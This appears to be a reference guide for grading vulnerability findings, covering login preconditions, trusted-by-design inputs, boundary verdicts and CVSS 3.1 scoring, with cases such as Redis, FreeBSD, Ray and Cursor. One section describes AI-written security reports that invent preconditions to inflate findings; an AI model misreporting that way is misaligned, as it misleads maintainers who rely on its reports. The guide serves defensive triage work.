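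This is useful for deciding where to look, and it makes the grader record who can reach a piece of code separately from what the code can do. It cannot grade a finding, though, because a program has an attack surface whether or not it has any bugs. In the example, five routines that only administrators can reach also count as much as one that anyone can reach, even if the administrators could gain nothing from them. Totals of AI-found bugs have the same problem. Manadhata and Wing meant the metric for comparing similar systems, and tried it on two file-transfer servers and two mail servers. It would not help compare a flaw in a database with a flaw in an operating system.

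The term "attack surface" has since spread far beyond these two methods. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review, selected 644 papers that use it and examined whether a single definition could fit them. When a report says a finding exposes "a large attack surface", the grader should therefore ask what the report's writer counted.

Howard's later work, *Attack Surface*, discusses anonymous code paths, meaning code that runs for people who have not logged in. This idea is more helpful for judging a single bug, since a grader can check whether the faulty code runs before or after the login check. If it runs before, the attacker needs no account, even when the code belongs to a feature that only account holders use.

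### Bugs behind a login

Suppose a company runs bookkeeping software for 400 small firms on shared servers. Each firm has clerks, who enter invoices, and an administrator, who controls that firm's books. An AI system reports that a logged-in user can upload an invoice template that makes the server run the user's commands. How much the login requirement matters depends on who can get an account.

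| Who can get a suitable login | What the condition amounts to |
|---|---|
| Anyone, through a free trial | Very little, since a stranger needs only an email address |
| Firms that pass a credit check | A moderate obstacle, since an attacker must pose as a business or steal a login |
| Clerks whom a firm employs | A larger obstacle, since the attacker must be an insider or steal a clerk's login |
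| The company's own system administrators | Possibly the whole finding, since these people already control the servers |

The grader then compares what the role permits with what the flaw adds. A clerk can already read their own firm's invoices, so reading them through the template gains nothing, but using it to read another firm's invoices crosses a boundary. The word "administrator" can mislead because a firm's administrator has full control of one set of books and no rights over the other 399. A flaw that only firms' administrators can use may still expose every customer.

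Several entries on Anthropic's list fit this pattern. In Temporal, which runs long business processes, a user in one namespace could alter or delete processes in another on the same group of servers. In Gitea, which stores source code, a key for one project could expose data from others. A flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, let a malicious container write to the host computer. Anthropic lists the Temporal flaw as low severity, which may be fair where colleagues share the servers. The flaw would matter more to a provider that sells space to competing customers, but in both settings one user can reach something that belongs to another.

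A required login counts as an obstacle even though attackers often steal passwords, because a stolen login only lets the thief do what the account's owner could do. Theft is still a real route and belongs in the notes. With a clerk's stolen login, an attacker can use the template flaw to get from one firm's invoices to the books of 400 firms. An attacker with the login of the company's own system administrator already has access to the servers and doesn't need the flaw.

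Anthropic's list includes a critical flaw in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system, that let attackers bypass authentication and obtain administrator rights. Until an operator installs the fix, attackers can use those rights to reach other flaws in the same installation that require an administrator. A grader should credit the combination of the login flaw and another flaw only if someone has shown that the two work together, and should otherwise record each with its own starting point.

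### A login that many servers never ask for

In October 2025 the developers of Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, fixed CVE-2025-49844, a memory error about 13 years old that researchers at the security company Wiz had reported. In *Security Advisory*, the notice from the company behind Redis, Lakhani (2025) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 but explains that an attacker must first gain authenticated access. The attacker could then submit a Lua script, escape the sandbox in which Redis runs such scripts, and potentially run code on the server.

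The score of 10.0 is slightly too high. GitHub, which issued the CVE record, published that score beside ratings that produce 9.9, as a copy in GCVE's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) shows. The US National Vulnerability Database calculates 9.9 from the same ratings, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Redis* (2025) also uses 9.9. Schaumann (2025) pointed out the difference within days in *redis*, a message to a security mailing list. These ratings would produce 10.0 only if the attacker needed no privileges, so a score of 10.0 wrongly implies that the attacker doesn't need to log in.

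The Lua flaw scores so high, even though it is behind a login, because it lets a client take control of the computer running the database. Redis's documentation describes the database as built for trusted clients in trusted environments, and ordinary clients may use every command, so most complaints about what a client can do to the data would be pointless. But Redis also promises that access to the database "should never result in the ability to control the system".

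According to the same documentation, a client allowed to change certain settings can make Redis write files wherever the client chooses, which may be enough to compromise the computer without the Lua flaw. The flaw therefore adds little where an operator allows clients to change those settings, but much more where clients can run scripts and cannot change the settings. Redis says that companies that rent out Redis should restrict their customers in this way. These companies also have the most to lose if a customer gets onto the underlying machine. Wiz's *RediShell* lists the managed services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those affected.

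Whether an attacker needs a password depends on the installation. Redis' *3 critical points about security* says the default password is "set to none". Since version 3.2.0, a safeguard called protected mode has limited standard installations without a password to answering programs on the same computer. The official container image, a ready-made package that many cloud users install, turns protected mode off so that other containers can connect. If an operator then opens the container's port to the internet without setting a password, anyone counts as an "authenticated user" and can send scripts, which Redis also accepts by default.

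Wiz estimated that about 330,000 Redis servers were exposed to the internet in October 2025 and that about 60,000 had no authentication. If all 60,000 were among the exposed servers, as Wiz's account suggests, they made up roughly 18% of them. Wiz sells cloud security and had found the flaw, so it had some incentive to report a large number, but an older survey makes the share plausible. In Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020), about 75% of just over 100,000 exposed Redis servers required a login and 9% were in protected mode. Another 13% returned their version, which suggests that they had neither protection.

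The scanning company Criminal IP found 8,500 servers on 27 October 2025, but it counted only those its own system had tagged with this CVE, while Wiz counted exposed servers. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that operators had repaired the other 320,000 in three weeks.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) gives the flaw high priority because it is "likely easy to exploit in the default configuration". That may well be true for a program on the same computer or another container on the same private network, but not for a stranger on the internet facing a standard installation in protected mode. The grader should therefore record two starting points. A client allowed to run scripts can cross the boundary between Redis and its host computer with default settings, while an outsider with no login can do so only if the operator has left the server open.

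Wiz also writes that the flaw gives an attacker full access to the host. Redis recommends running the database under an account with few rights, in which case an attacker's code would start with only those rights. If the database runs in a container, the code would start inside that container. Reaching the rest of the host might take another flaw, so the grader should note which account the database runs under before accepting Wiz's description.

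### The FreeBSD flaw and who can use it

CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD, is one of the main examples in the post on Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited the flaw with no human help after the initial request, and that it gives complete control of a server to "an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet". The flaw is in the code that checks signed messages when an operator secures NFS (a system for sharing files over a network) with Kerberos (a system for logging in across many computers). Exploiting it lets an attacker run code in the kernel.

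The official advisory, FreeBSD (2026), contradicts itself about whether the attacker must log in. Its description of the problem says the attack "does not require the client to authenticate itself first". A paragraph later, under "Impact", it attributes the attack to "an authenticated user" who can send data to the NFS server. FreeBSD copied both passages into its CVE record and published no CVSS score. The only score in CVE Program's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which rated the flaw 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker needs low privileges. If the attacker needed no privileges and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would be 9.8.

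The FreeBSD developer who wrote the fix also described the flaw in a short note, *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026). Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, published in June, contains its original report to FreeBSD.

| Document | Date in 2026 | Who can carry out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report to FreeBSD | 19 March | An "unauthenticated network attacker" who can reach an NFS server with a "non-standard" module loaded |
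| markj's note on the fix | 24 March | "an unauthenticated user" |
| FreeBSD's advisory, problem description | 26 March | A client who has not authenticated |
| FreeBSD's advisory, impact | 26 March | "an authenticated user" who can reach the NFS server while the module is loaded |
| CISA's rating | 26 March | Someone with low privileges |
| Carlini and colleagues' post | 7 April | "an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet" |

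The evidence favours Anthropic's claim that an attacker doesn't need to log in. The developer who repaired the code agreed that no account is needed, and half of the advisory supports this. The faulty step comes before the server verifies the message's signature, so a failed login would come too late to stop the attack. Anthropic's report describes a successful test against a standard FreeBSD 14.4 system by someone without an account on it. Even flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), which attacks Anthropic's claims about novelty and autonomy at length, does not dispute this point.

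Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) doesn't prove that every attack needs a login, though it might seem to. Three days after the advisory, the firm had an older Claude model build a working attack in a laboratory that included a Kerberos server, and the prompts show a researcher asking why that server was required. That attack used a login, but a single successful attack without one is enough to show that the login is unnecessary.

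CISA's rating is also weak evidence that the attacker needs a login. The agency added it within hours of publication, most likely from the advisory's text, and the advisory's sentence about impact would explain its choice. The rating therefore probably doesn't confirm the advisory independently. CISA later updated the record to note that a public attack existed, but did not change the privileges rating. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) still showed 8.8 as the only score in June.

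"Anywhere on the internet" is harder to defend, because the attacker has to reach the NFS server and operators normally keep such servers on internal networks. The server must also have loaded the kgssapi kernel module, which FreeBSD needs for Kerberos-secured NFS. FreeBSD states that kernels without it are not vulnerable, so the operators at risk were those who had set up stronger login security for their shared files. Carlini's report to FreeBSD called the module "non-standard" near the top, but the April post's account of the flaw omits it and says that anyone can take over "a machine running NFS". The security company Penligent similarly concluded that FreeBSD's wording does not support applying the claim to all NFS servers.

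A remote attacker also has to know certain values specific to the server. If the operator has enabled version 4 of NFS, the server reveals them to anyone who can connect. Otherwise the attacker has to guess among about four billion possibilities, which Anthropic's report calls "somewhat mitigating". A user with an ordinary account on the server can read the values directly, and the report includes a test in which such a user became root. Participants in a FreeBSD forum thread, *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours*, said that version 4 is off by default and that nobody should expose NFS to the public internet. Forum posts are weak evidence of how people configure real servers, but these are consistent with the conditions in Anthropic's report.

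Neither the advisory nor the report estimates how many servers met all the conditions, and multiplying rough guesses would be unreliable. Suppose 10% of FreeBSD's NFS servers load the module and 20% enable version 4. If the two choices were unrelated, 2% would do both. But an operator who sets up Kerberos may also prefer the newer version, so as many as 10% could do both.

The record therefore supports a reading between the two published ones, in which the flaw crosses a boundary only under certain conditions. The attacker needs no account, but the server must offer NFS to the attacker's network with the Kerberos module loaded. In addition, either the server must run NFS version 4 or the attacker must guess or otherwise learn the missing values. The finding is still impressive because, when these conditions hold, a stranger can go from no rights to full control of the machine.

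### A form for recording preconditions

The form below records the attacker's starting rights separately from the damage and has space to note disagreements between sources. "None" means the grader checked and found no such condition, so if the answer isn't known, the entry should be "unknown".

| Entry | Redis, CVE-2025-49844 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Network position | Able to connect to the Redis server | Able to connect to the NFS server, or already on the machine |
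| Account and role | A client who may run Lua scripts; anyone who can connect if there is no password | None for the remote route; any ordinary account for the local route |
| Configuration | Scripting on, as by default; for outsiders, a server open to their network without a login | NFS server running and kgssapi module loaded, neither by default |
| User action | None | None |
| Knowledge | The password, if the operator set one | Values particular to the server, which NFS version 4 reveals and local users can read |
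| What the attacker could already do | Read and change data in the database, within the client's permissions | Remote: connect to the server. Local: use an ordinary account |
| Number of exposed servers | About 330,000, of which about 60,000 had no login, by Wiz's estimate in October 2025 | Unknown |
| Disagreement between sources | 10.0 or 9.9; the ratings give 9.9 | Login needed or not; the fix and the test support "not" |

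## Judging inputs and interfaces that are trusted by design

Most programs act on some inputs without defending against them. A web server applies whatever its configuration file contains, and a programming tool runs the code its user gives it. Developers trust these inputs by design, along with certain interfaces and roles. The grader records where the attacker starts, then compares what the design already lets someone in that position do with what the flaw lets them do. The flaw crosses a trust boundary only if it lets them do something the design does not already allow.

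A claim about the database PostgreSQL fails this comparison. *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating* (Gooding, 2024) reports that someone obtained a CVE record in 2023 by arguing that repeatedly signaling PostgreSQL to reload its settings could stop it from working. On Linux, only the machine's administrator or the account that runs the database can send those signals, and either could shut the database down directly.

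The comparison is harder when it isn't obvious who controls the trusted input. The table lists five common kinds.

| Trusted by design | Who should control it | What that person can already do | When a flaw in it would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The administrator | Change or stop the program | Someone else can write the file, or the program loads one from a downloaded folder |
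| Plugin | Whoever installs it | Run code with the program's rights | The developers promise to confine plugins, or the program installs them without asking |
| Administrator console | Administrators | Change everything the console covers | Some administrators have limited roles, or an outsider can send the console commands |
| Function documented as taking trusted input | The programmer who calls it | Choose what to pass in | Ordinary programs pass it data from strangers |
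| Tool that runs code | People allowed to submit code | Run anything they like | Strangers can submit code, or the developers promise a sandbox |

A flaw in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), fits the first row. A developer may put commands in a project's settings file, and Kiro could run them when the project was opened. But Kiro's AI agent could also write to that file, which gave someone else a way to add commands. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AWS assigned the flaw a CVE identifier and fixed it.

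### Reports that invent their own conditions

AI-written vulnerability reports often assume that the attacker already controls a trusted input. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), a developer who publishes as defnull describes reports that assume an earlier breach, or a use that violates the software's stated assumptions, then show what happens and present the result as a new vulnerability. Even correct code can fail such a test, because an interface built for trusted input cannot recognise every malicious input.

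The post gives four examples that defnull actually received:

- A web application publishes the files in a public folder. If the folder contains a link to a sensitive system file, visitors may be able to read that file.
- A web framework lets programmers add headers, which are lines of technical information, to the pages they send. If a programmer copies a stranger's text into a header unchecked, and the software that delivers the page also ignores the web's standards, an attacker can tamper with what other visitors receive.
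- A web server signs the cookies it stores in visitors' browsers, so that it can recognise them as its own. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can forge a cookie that makes the server run commands.
- An internal function fails on malformed text. The finder demonstrated this by calling the function directly, which skipped the checks that normally surround it.

Both reports depend entirely on an assumption. The first assumes that an attacker can get the link into the folder, but doesn't explain how. The second assumes that two other groups of developers each make a mistake, and the framework's developers can't fix either mistake.

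The cookie report deserves more credit than defnull gives it. The key's owner runs the server and can already run commands on it, but a thief who has only the key cannot. The thief could forge cookies and perhaps pose as other users even without the flaw, but the flaw lets them take over the server. Developers sometimes publish such keys by accident, so an attacker could realistically have one.

The post does allow for cases like this. If a real bug greatly increases the impact of another common bug, defnull thinks the developers should fix it but that it usually doesn't need a CVE record. That is reasonable advice for a maintainer with limited time, but a grader still has to record what the flaw adds, whether or not it gets a CVE record.

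In defnull's experience, models fabricate conditions most often when someone explicitly asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is plausible, but the post contains no counts, so it can't show how common the problem is. *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who sort bug reports for Chromium (the browser on which Google builds Chrome), gives a similar warning. It advises them to be very sceptical when an AI report explains only in prose how a program would reach the dangerous state, because AI systems invent such explanations. It recommends a detailed analysis only if the report contains a plausible demonstration or a valid-looking crash trace.

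The report about the internal function shows that a demonstration isn't enough by itself. It has to start where the attacker starts and go through the same checks. defnull suggests asking for the full attack chain under realistic conditions, or for real examples of how the preconditions could arise. If the preconditions include a breach, which is sometimes worse than the reported flaw, the grader should judge only what the flaw adds to what the attacker already gained from the breach.

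### When the library and its caller could both be at fault

A library is code that other programmers build into their own programs, so its developers often can't know where its inputs will come from. The *ip* package, a small library for handling internet addresses, had more than 16 million downloads a week in July 2024, and over 3,500 other projects depended on it. One of its functions checks whether an address is public or belongs to a private network. Because of a bug, CVE-2023-42282, the function classified some private addresses as public when they were written in unusual formats.

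A program might use this function to protect its internal network. For example, a website that fetches pictures from addresses supplied by visitors might first check that each address is public. If the check wrongly accepts an internal address, a visitor can make the website's server contact internal machines that the visitor could not reach directly.

Fedor Indutny, who maintains the package, called the security impact "rather dubious". According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), he argued that addresses usually come from the operating system, so programs would rarely pass untrusted input to the function. Other developers replied with scenarios in which the bug could cause harm, and some gave examples of real software that would be open to attack. JFrog sells tools for finding such flaws, but it doesn't take a position on who is to blame.

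Indutny argued from how people normally use the function and, as reported, cited no written rule against passing it untrusted addresses. This case also differs from the header report because the framework there did what the programmer asked, whereas this function returned a wrong answer to the only question it is meant to answer. A programmer who relied on it as a security check may have been careless, but the library's error let the visitor through.

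The grader doesn't need to divide the blame. The bug crosses a boundary only in programs that use the function to guard sensitive code and pass it a user's input, the condition stated in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-42282 ip*. It would be wrong to count 3,500 vulnerabilities because 3,500 projects include the library, or to count none because most of them are probably safe.

Public sources disagree widely about this bug because they treat the condition differently. The finder filed it as critical, with a score of 9.8. Gooding reports that GitHub lowered its own rating to low after Indutny temporarily made the project read-only in protest. Debian's *CVE-2023-42282* calls it a "minor issue", while OSV's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still had the 9.8 score in October 2026. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024), doesn't carry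 the formal "disputed" tag, so a search for tagged records only would miss this argument.

### Ray's trusted network

The question raised by the *ip* dispute over a small function also arises for a whole product. Ray, an AI computing framework, is designed to run other people's code. In November 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex disclosed five flaws in it. Anyscale, which develops Ray, responded in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023).

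A flaw in Ray's dashboard, its control page, let a malformed request run commands. Anyscale fixed it but called it a bug rather than a vulnerability, because anyone who could send the malformed request could also send an ordinary one asking Ray to run the same commands. That reasoning is correct, and a grader should likewise compare what a flaw lets someone do with what they could already do without it.

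CVE-2023-48022 refers to Ray's lack of a login. Ray's developers place its security boundary outside the cluster, the group of machines that Ray controls, and expect operators to keep strangers out of the network. Anyscale therefore concluded that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It had avoided adding one because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect the network, but it now promised one as an extra layer of defence. Ray's *Security* documentation likewise makes operators responsible for isolating their clusters and running only trusted code.

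The assumption was documented and had a sensible reason, but many operators did not follow it. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each containing many machines. The earliest evidence of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE record appeared. Attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and stole database passwords, keys to other machines and credentials for payment services. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have reached were worth almost a billion dollars, but this figure does not measure victims' losses.

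Some of the exposure resulted from official instructions. According to Oligo Security, Ray's deployment guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, encouraged operators to make the dashboard listen on every network connection. This removes one obstacle to reaching the dashboard from the internet, though it doesn't put it there by itself. Many scanning tools also didn't warn operators, because they ignore records tagged "disputed". MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still carried that tag after an update in December 2025.

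Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool for checking whether a cluster was accidentally exposed, but the attacks continued. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new group whose malware spread from one exposed cluster to another, possibly since September 2024. GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, and within days they had moved to GitHub. When their project there disappeared on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

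Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. Their figure of more than 230,000 exposed servers includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, so it is not a count of victims. They also write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which is close to Anyscale's position. The two sides agree about what the code does, and their dispute is over whether a stranger's ability to use it counts as a vulnerability.

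Anyscale has since added an optional login based on a secret token, starting with Ray 2.52.0 in November 2025. That month, the security company VulnCheck published a separate advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, which gives the decision to leave the login off by default a score of 9.3. Someone adding up advisories could now count nearly the same weakness twice. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on one machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters.

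A related flaw let outsiders reach a trusted interface even when the operator had kept it off the internet. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where only local programs should be able to send it code. In versions before 2.52.0, a malicious web page opened in Firefox or Safari could get around the check meant to block browsers and let the page's owner run commands on the laptop without the developer knowing. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) accepts that this was a vulnerability. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it.

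In both Ray cases, the attacker sends code to an interface designed to run it. Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability because operators were responsible for keeping untrusted users from reaching the interface. It fixed the browser flaw because Ray itself was supposed to block requests from web pages.

### The dispute over opening a repository in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard reported that when a developer opened a repository in Cursor on Windows, the editor would immediately run a program with a particular name if the repository's top folder contained one. The program ran without a warning and with all the developer's rights, and no AI model was involved.

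HackerOne, which runs Cursor's bug bounty programme, first closed the report as out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the problem and passed it to Cursor in January 2026. Mindgard then asked for updates for months without getting a substantive reply, and published the details on 14 July in *Cursor 0day*.

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) calls this a shared responsibility. Customers choose which repositories, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor, so the company's reward programme generally excludes problems that require one of these to be malicious already. Cursor also stressed that the preconditions were narrow, and pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. It admitted it should have replied to Mindgard sooner.

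Mindgard answers in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them and do not expect this to run anything. Cursor's Workspace Trust is off by default, and its restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also lists several other programming tools whose developers treated the same kind of flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it.

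Mindgard has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells security testing for AI systems and its first post argues that companies increasingly need such testing. The post is also careless in places, giving the number of Cursor releases since the report as "197+" in one passage and "more than 70" in another. Mindgard's founder confirmed to The Hacker News that it had last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, so it hadn't shown that the latest version in July was still vulnerable. But the central finding doesn't depend on trusting Mindgard, because Cursor never denied the behaviour and later removed it. By August, Cursor had changed how the editor finds the program it needs and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

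Cursor's argument isn't convincing, because the developer in Mindgard's report only opened a folder, and people need to look at code before they can decide whether to trust it. The argument would be convincing if the developer had asked Cursor to run the repository's code, since someone who runs a stranger's program accepts the risk that it is malicious. Workspace Trust also shows that Cursor expected some folders to be untrusted.

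Nobody has published a test of whether Workspace Trust would have stopped the flaw. The setting would have helped only if Cursor checked it before looking for the program. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another AI coding tool, had a similar flaw and ran the planted program before asking whether the user trusted the folder, according to The Hacker News.

The security company Cymulate found that flaw and reported several like it, and the vendors responded very differently. GitHub paid a reward and then lowered the severity to low. Google agreed that the flaw in its Gemini CLI was valid but had not released a fix by June 2026. OpenAI closed the report about its Codex app because an attacker who could replace the program would already have access to the system. That would be a good reason if the attacker had to break into the machine first, but here the developer downloads the attacker's program along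 with the repository. Cursor closed a report about its own command-line tool for a similar reason. A vendor's reason for rejecting a report is therefore sound only if it correctly describes how the input arrives.

### Five questions that separate the cases

The most important question is whether someone outside the trusted group can supply the trusted input. If not, the other questions hardly matter. The grader should look for direct routes and also for indirect ones, such as a web page that sends commands to a local program, a repository that a developer downloads, or a crafted disk image on a system like Ubuntu, which let ordinary users mount such images.

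The grader also checks whether the developers documented the assumption, and when. Anyscale could point to a written rule that operators must isolate Ray. Indutny's argument was weaker because it relied on what callers usually do, though it may still be right about most programs. Even a clear rule mainly settles who should have prevented the problem, and a stranger can still connect to a server left open.

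Defaults show what happens to users who never read the rule. Cursor left Workspace Trust off by default, so most developers presumably worked without it. Red Hat, by contrast, isolates Ray clusters by default in its OpenShift AI 3.0 platform. As long as that isolation works, outsiders gain nothing from Ray's missing login.

A sensible default can still fail if ordinary deployments don't respect the assumption behind it. Official setup guides, popular templates and scans for exposed servers are useful evidence of whether they do. A single unusual installation shows only that a violation is possible, but attackers compromised hundreds of Ray clusters, so violations there were common enough to exploit as a business.

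Finally, the grader asks whether the flaw makes another, lesser flaw serious. The signed-cookie flaw does, because it lets someone with a leaked key take control of the server. Anyone able to send Ray's malformed request could already run commands, so that flaw doesn't meet the test.

### The four boundary verdicts

The answers lead to one of four boundary verdicts. These verdicts are specific to this reference, so a vendor's "out of scope" label or a "disputed" tag doesn't correspond directly to any of them.

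- **Crosses a boundary by default.** With the settings the developers ship, and through things people ordinarily do, an attacker gains something the design did not grant them.
- **Crosses one only under stated conditions.** The attacker gains something only if a particular setting, use or separate flaw is present. The grader names the condition and gives evidence that it occurs.
- **Crosses none.** Everyone who can trigger the bug already has the power it gives, or the finding depends on a condition that nobody has shown to be realistic.
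- **Cannot be told from the public record.** A fact that would decide the matter is missing, and the grader says which one.

| Finding | Verdict | Deciding fact or condition |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL reload signals | Crosses none | The people who can send them can already stop the database |
| Link in a public folder | Crosses none, as reported | Nobody showed how an outsider could place the link |
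| Header function | Crosses none, as reported | The attack needs mistakes in two other pieces of software |
| Signed cookies | Only under stated conditions | The signing key has leaked |
| Internal text function | Cannot be told | Whether any public route reaches it with malformed text |
| *ip* package, CVE-2023-42282 | Only under stated conditions | A program uses the function as a security check on a stranger's input |
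| Ray's malformed request | Crosses none | The sender could already ask Ray to run the same commands |
| Ray's missing login, CVE-2023-48022 | Only under stated conditions | People the operator does not trust can reach the dashboard |
| Ray's browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593 | Crosses by default, before version 2.52.0 | A web page could reach Ray on a developer's own machine |
| Cursor on Windows, version 3.2.16 | Crosses by default | Opening an unfamiliar repository is ordinary use |
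| The same flaw with Workspace Trust on | Cannot be told | Whether Cursor checked the setting first |

Graders can misuse the conditional verdict, because almost any bug crosses a boundary if someone imagines enough conditions. A grader could make the header report conditional just by listing the two mistakes it requires. The grader therefore has to show that the condition occurs, for example by citing a real deployment or a setup guide that leads people into it. If a finder later identifies a widely used application that contains both mistakes, the grade should change.

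The verdict can also change when the software changes. On an older version of Ray, anyone who could reach the dashboard could run code without exploiting a bug. Once a cluster requires a token, a new bug that lets someone bypass it would cross a trust boundary.

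## Scoring severity with CVSS

After reaching a boundary verdict, the grader judges how serious the flaw is. Most public records express this as a score under CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score partly reflects boundaries but mixes them with other factors, so a flaw that only an administrator can exploit may score higher than one that any stranger can.

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its rules. The base score rates the flaw itself, assuming the reasonable worst case across the environments where the software runs. Further ratings adjust that score for factors that change over time, such as whether attack code is available, and for an organisation's own circumstances. Software makers and databases usually publish only the base score. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but many records still have scores from version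 3.1, released in 2019.

### The version 3.1 formula

The scorer rates eight properties of the flaw. Seven of the ratings have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which form of the formula applies.

| Property | What the scorer judges | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
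| Privileges Required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs first | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27; if Scope is changed, Low 0.68 and High 0.5 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone else must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much the attacker can read, alter or disable | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed |

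A security authority is whatever decides who may use which resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. The formula first combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The rest depends on Scope.

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × ISS | 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ |
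| Exploitability | 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI | The same, with the higher weights for PR |
| Base score | Impact + Exploitability | 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) |

The calculator caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

### One flaw scored six times

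Suppose an attacker with no privileges can exploit a flaw over the network, reliably and without anyone's help, and can then read, alter and disable everything the program controls. All three kinds of damage are rated High, so ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915. With Scope unchanged, Impact is 6.42 × 0.915, or about 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Impact and Exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

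Changing only the attacker's rights and Scope gives six scores.

| Rights needed | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Before cap and rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8, Critical |
| Low | Unchanged | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8, High |
| High | Unchanged | 5.87 | 1.23 | 7.11 | 7.2, High |
| None | Changed | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10.73 | 10.0, Critical |
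| Low | Changed | 6.05 | 3.11 | 9.89 | 9.9, Critical |
| High | Changed | 6.05 | 2.29 | 9.001 | 9.1, Critical |

Requiring administrator privileges lowers the score by at most 2.6 points, so the flaw is still High or Critical. A count of "High and Critical findings" would include it alongside flaws that give unauthenticated attackers access.

For the administrator-only flaw, the judgement about Scope changes the score by 1.9 points. When the attacker needs no rights, the score rises by only 0.2 because it is already close to 10. Scope therefore has the greatest effect on the findings whose boundaries people are most likely to dispute. The Redis flaw's 9.9 comes from the fifth row.

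Lesser damage lowers the score considerably. A flaw that lets a stranger cause only Low damage of all three kinds scores 7.3 with Scope unchanged, almost the same as the administrator-only flaw that causes total damage. An administrator-only flaw with a single Low impact scores 2.7, the score Adobe gave one of its shop flaws.

### When the administrator gains nothing

The 7.2 in the table is correct only if the administrator gains something. Under FIRST's rules, impact includes only the increase in access or some other new harm. The missing check on the shop's order screen causes neither, so all three impacts are None and the score is 0.0.

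This rule agrees with the boundary test, but the scorer has to know what the administrator could already do. Scorers who agree on every technical detail of Raymond's driver error, which an administrator triggers on the same machine, could still give it very different scores. One who accepts Microsoft's position on administrators and the kernel would give it 0.0. One who thinks the administrator gains full control of the kernel would give it 6.7 with Scope unchanged, or 8.2 if they also treat the kernel as a separate security authority.

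If the attacker gains something, the scorer records the final level of access rather than the size of the gain. If an attacker could already read some restricted data and the vulnerability lets them read all of it, confidentiality impact is rated High, the same as if they had started with no access.

Scope is also narrower than a trust boundary, so a grader can't use the Scope rating to decide whether a flaw crosses one. In the bookkeeping example, suppose a clerk can read and alter the books of the other 399 firms. The flaw crosses a boundary, but the same application controls all the books, so Scope is unchanged and the score is 8.1. If the clerk could instead learn one minor detail from the operating system underneath, Scope would change, but the score would be only 5.0.

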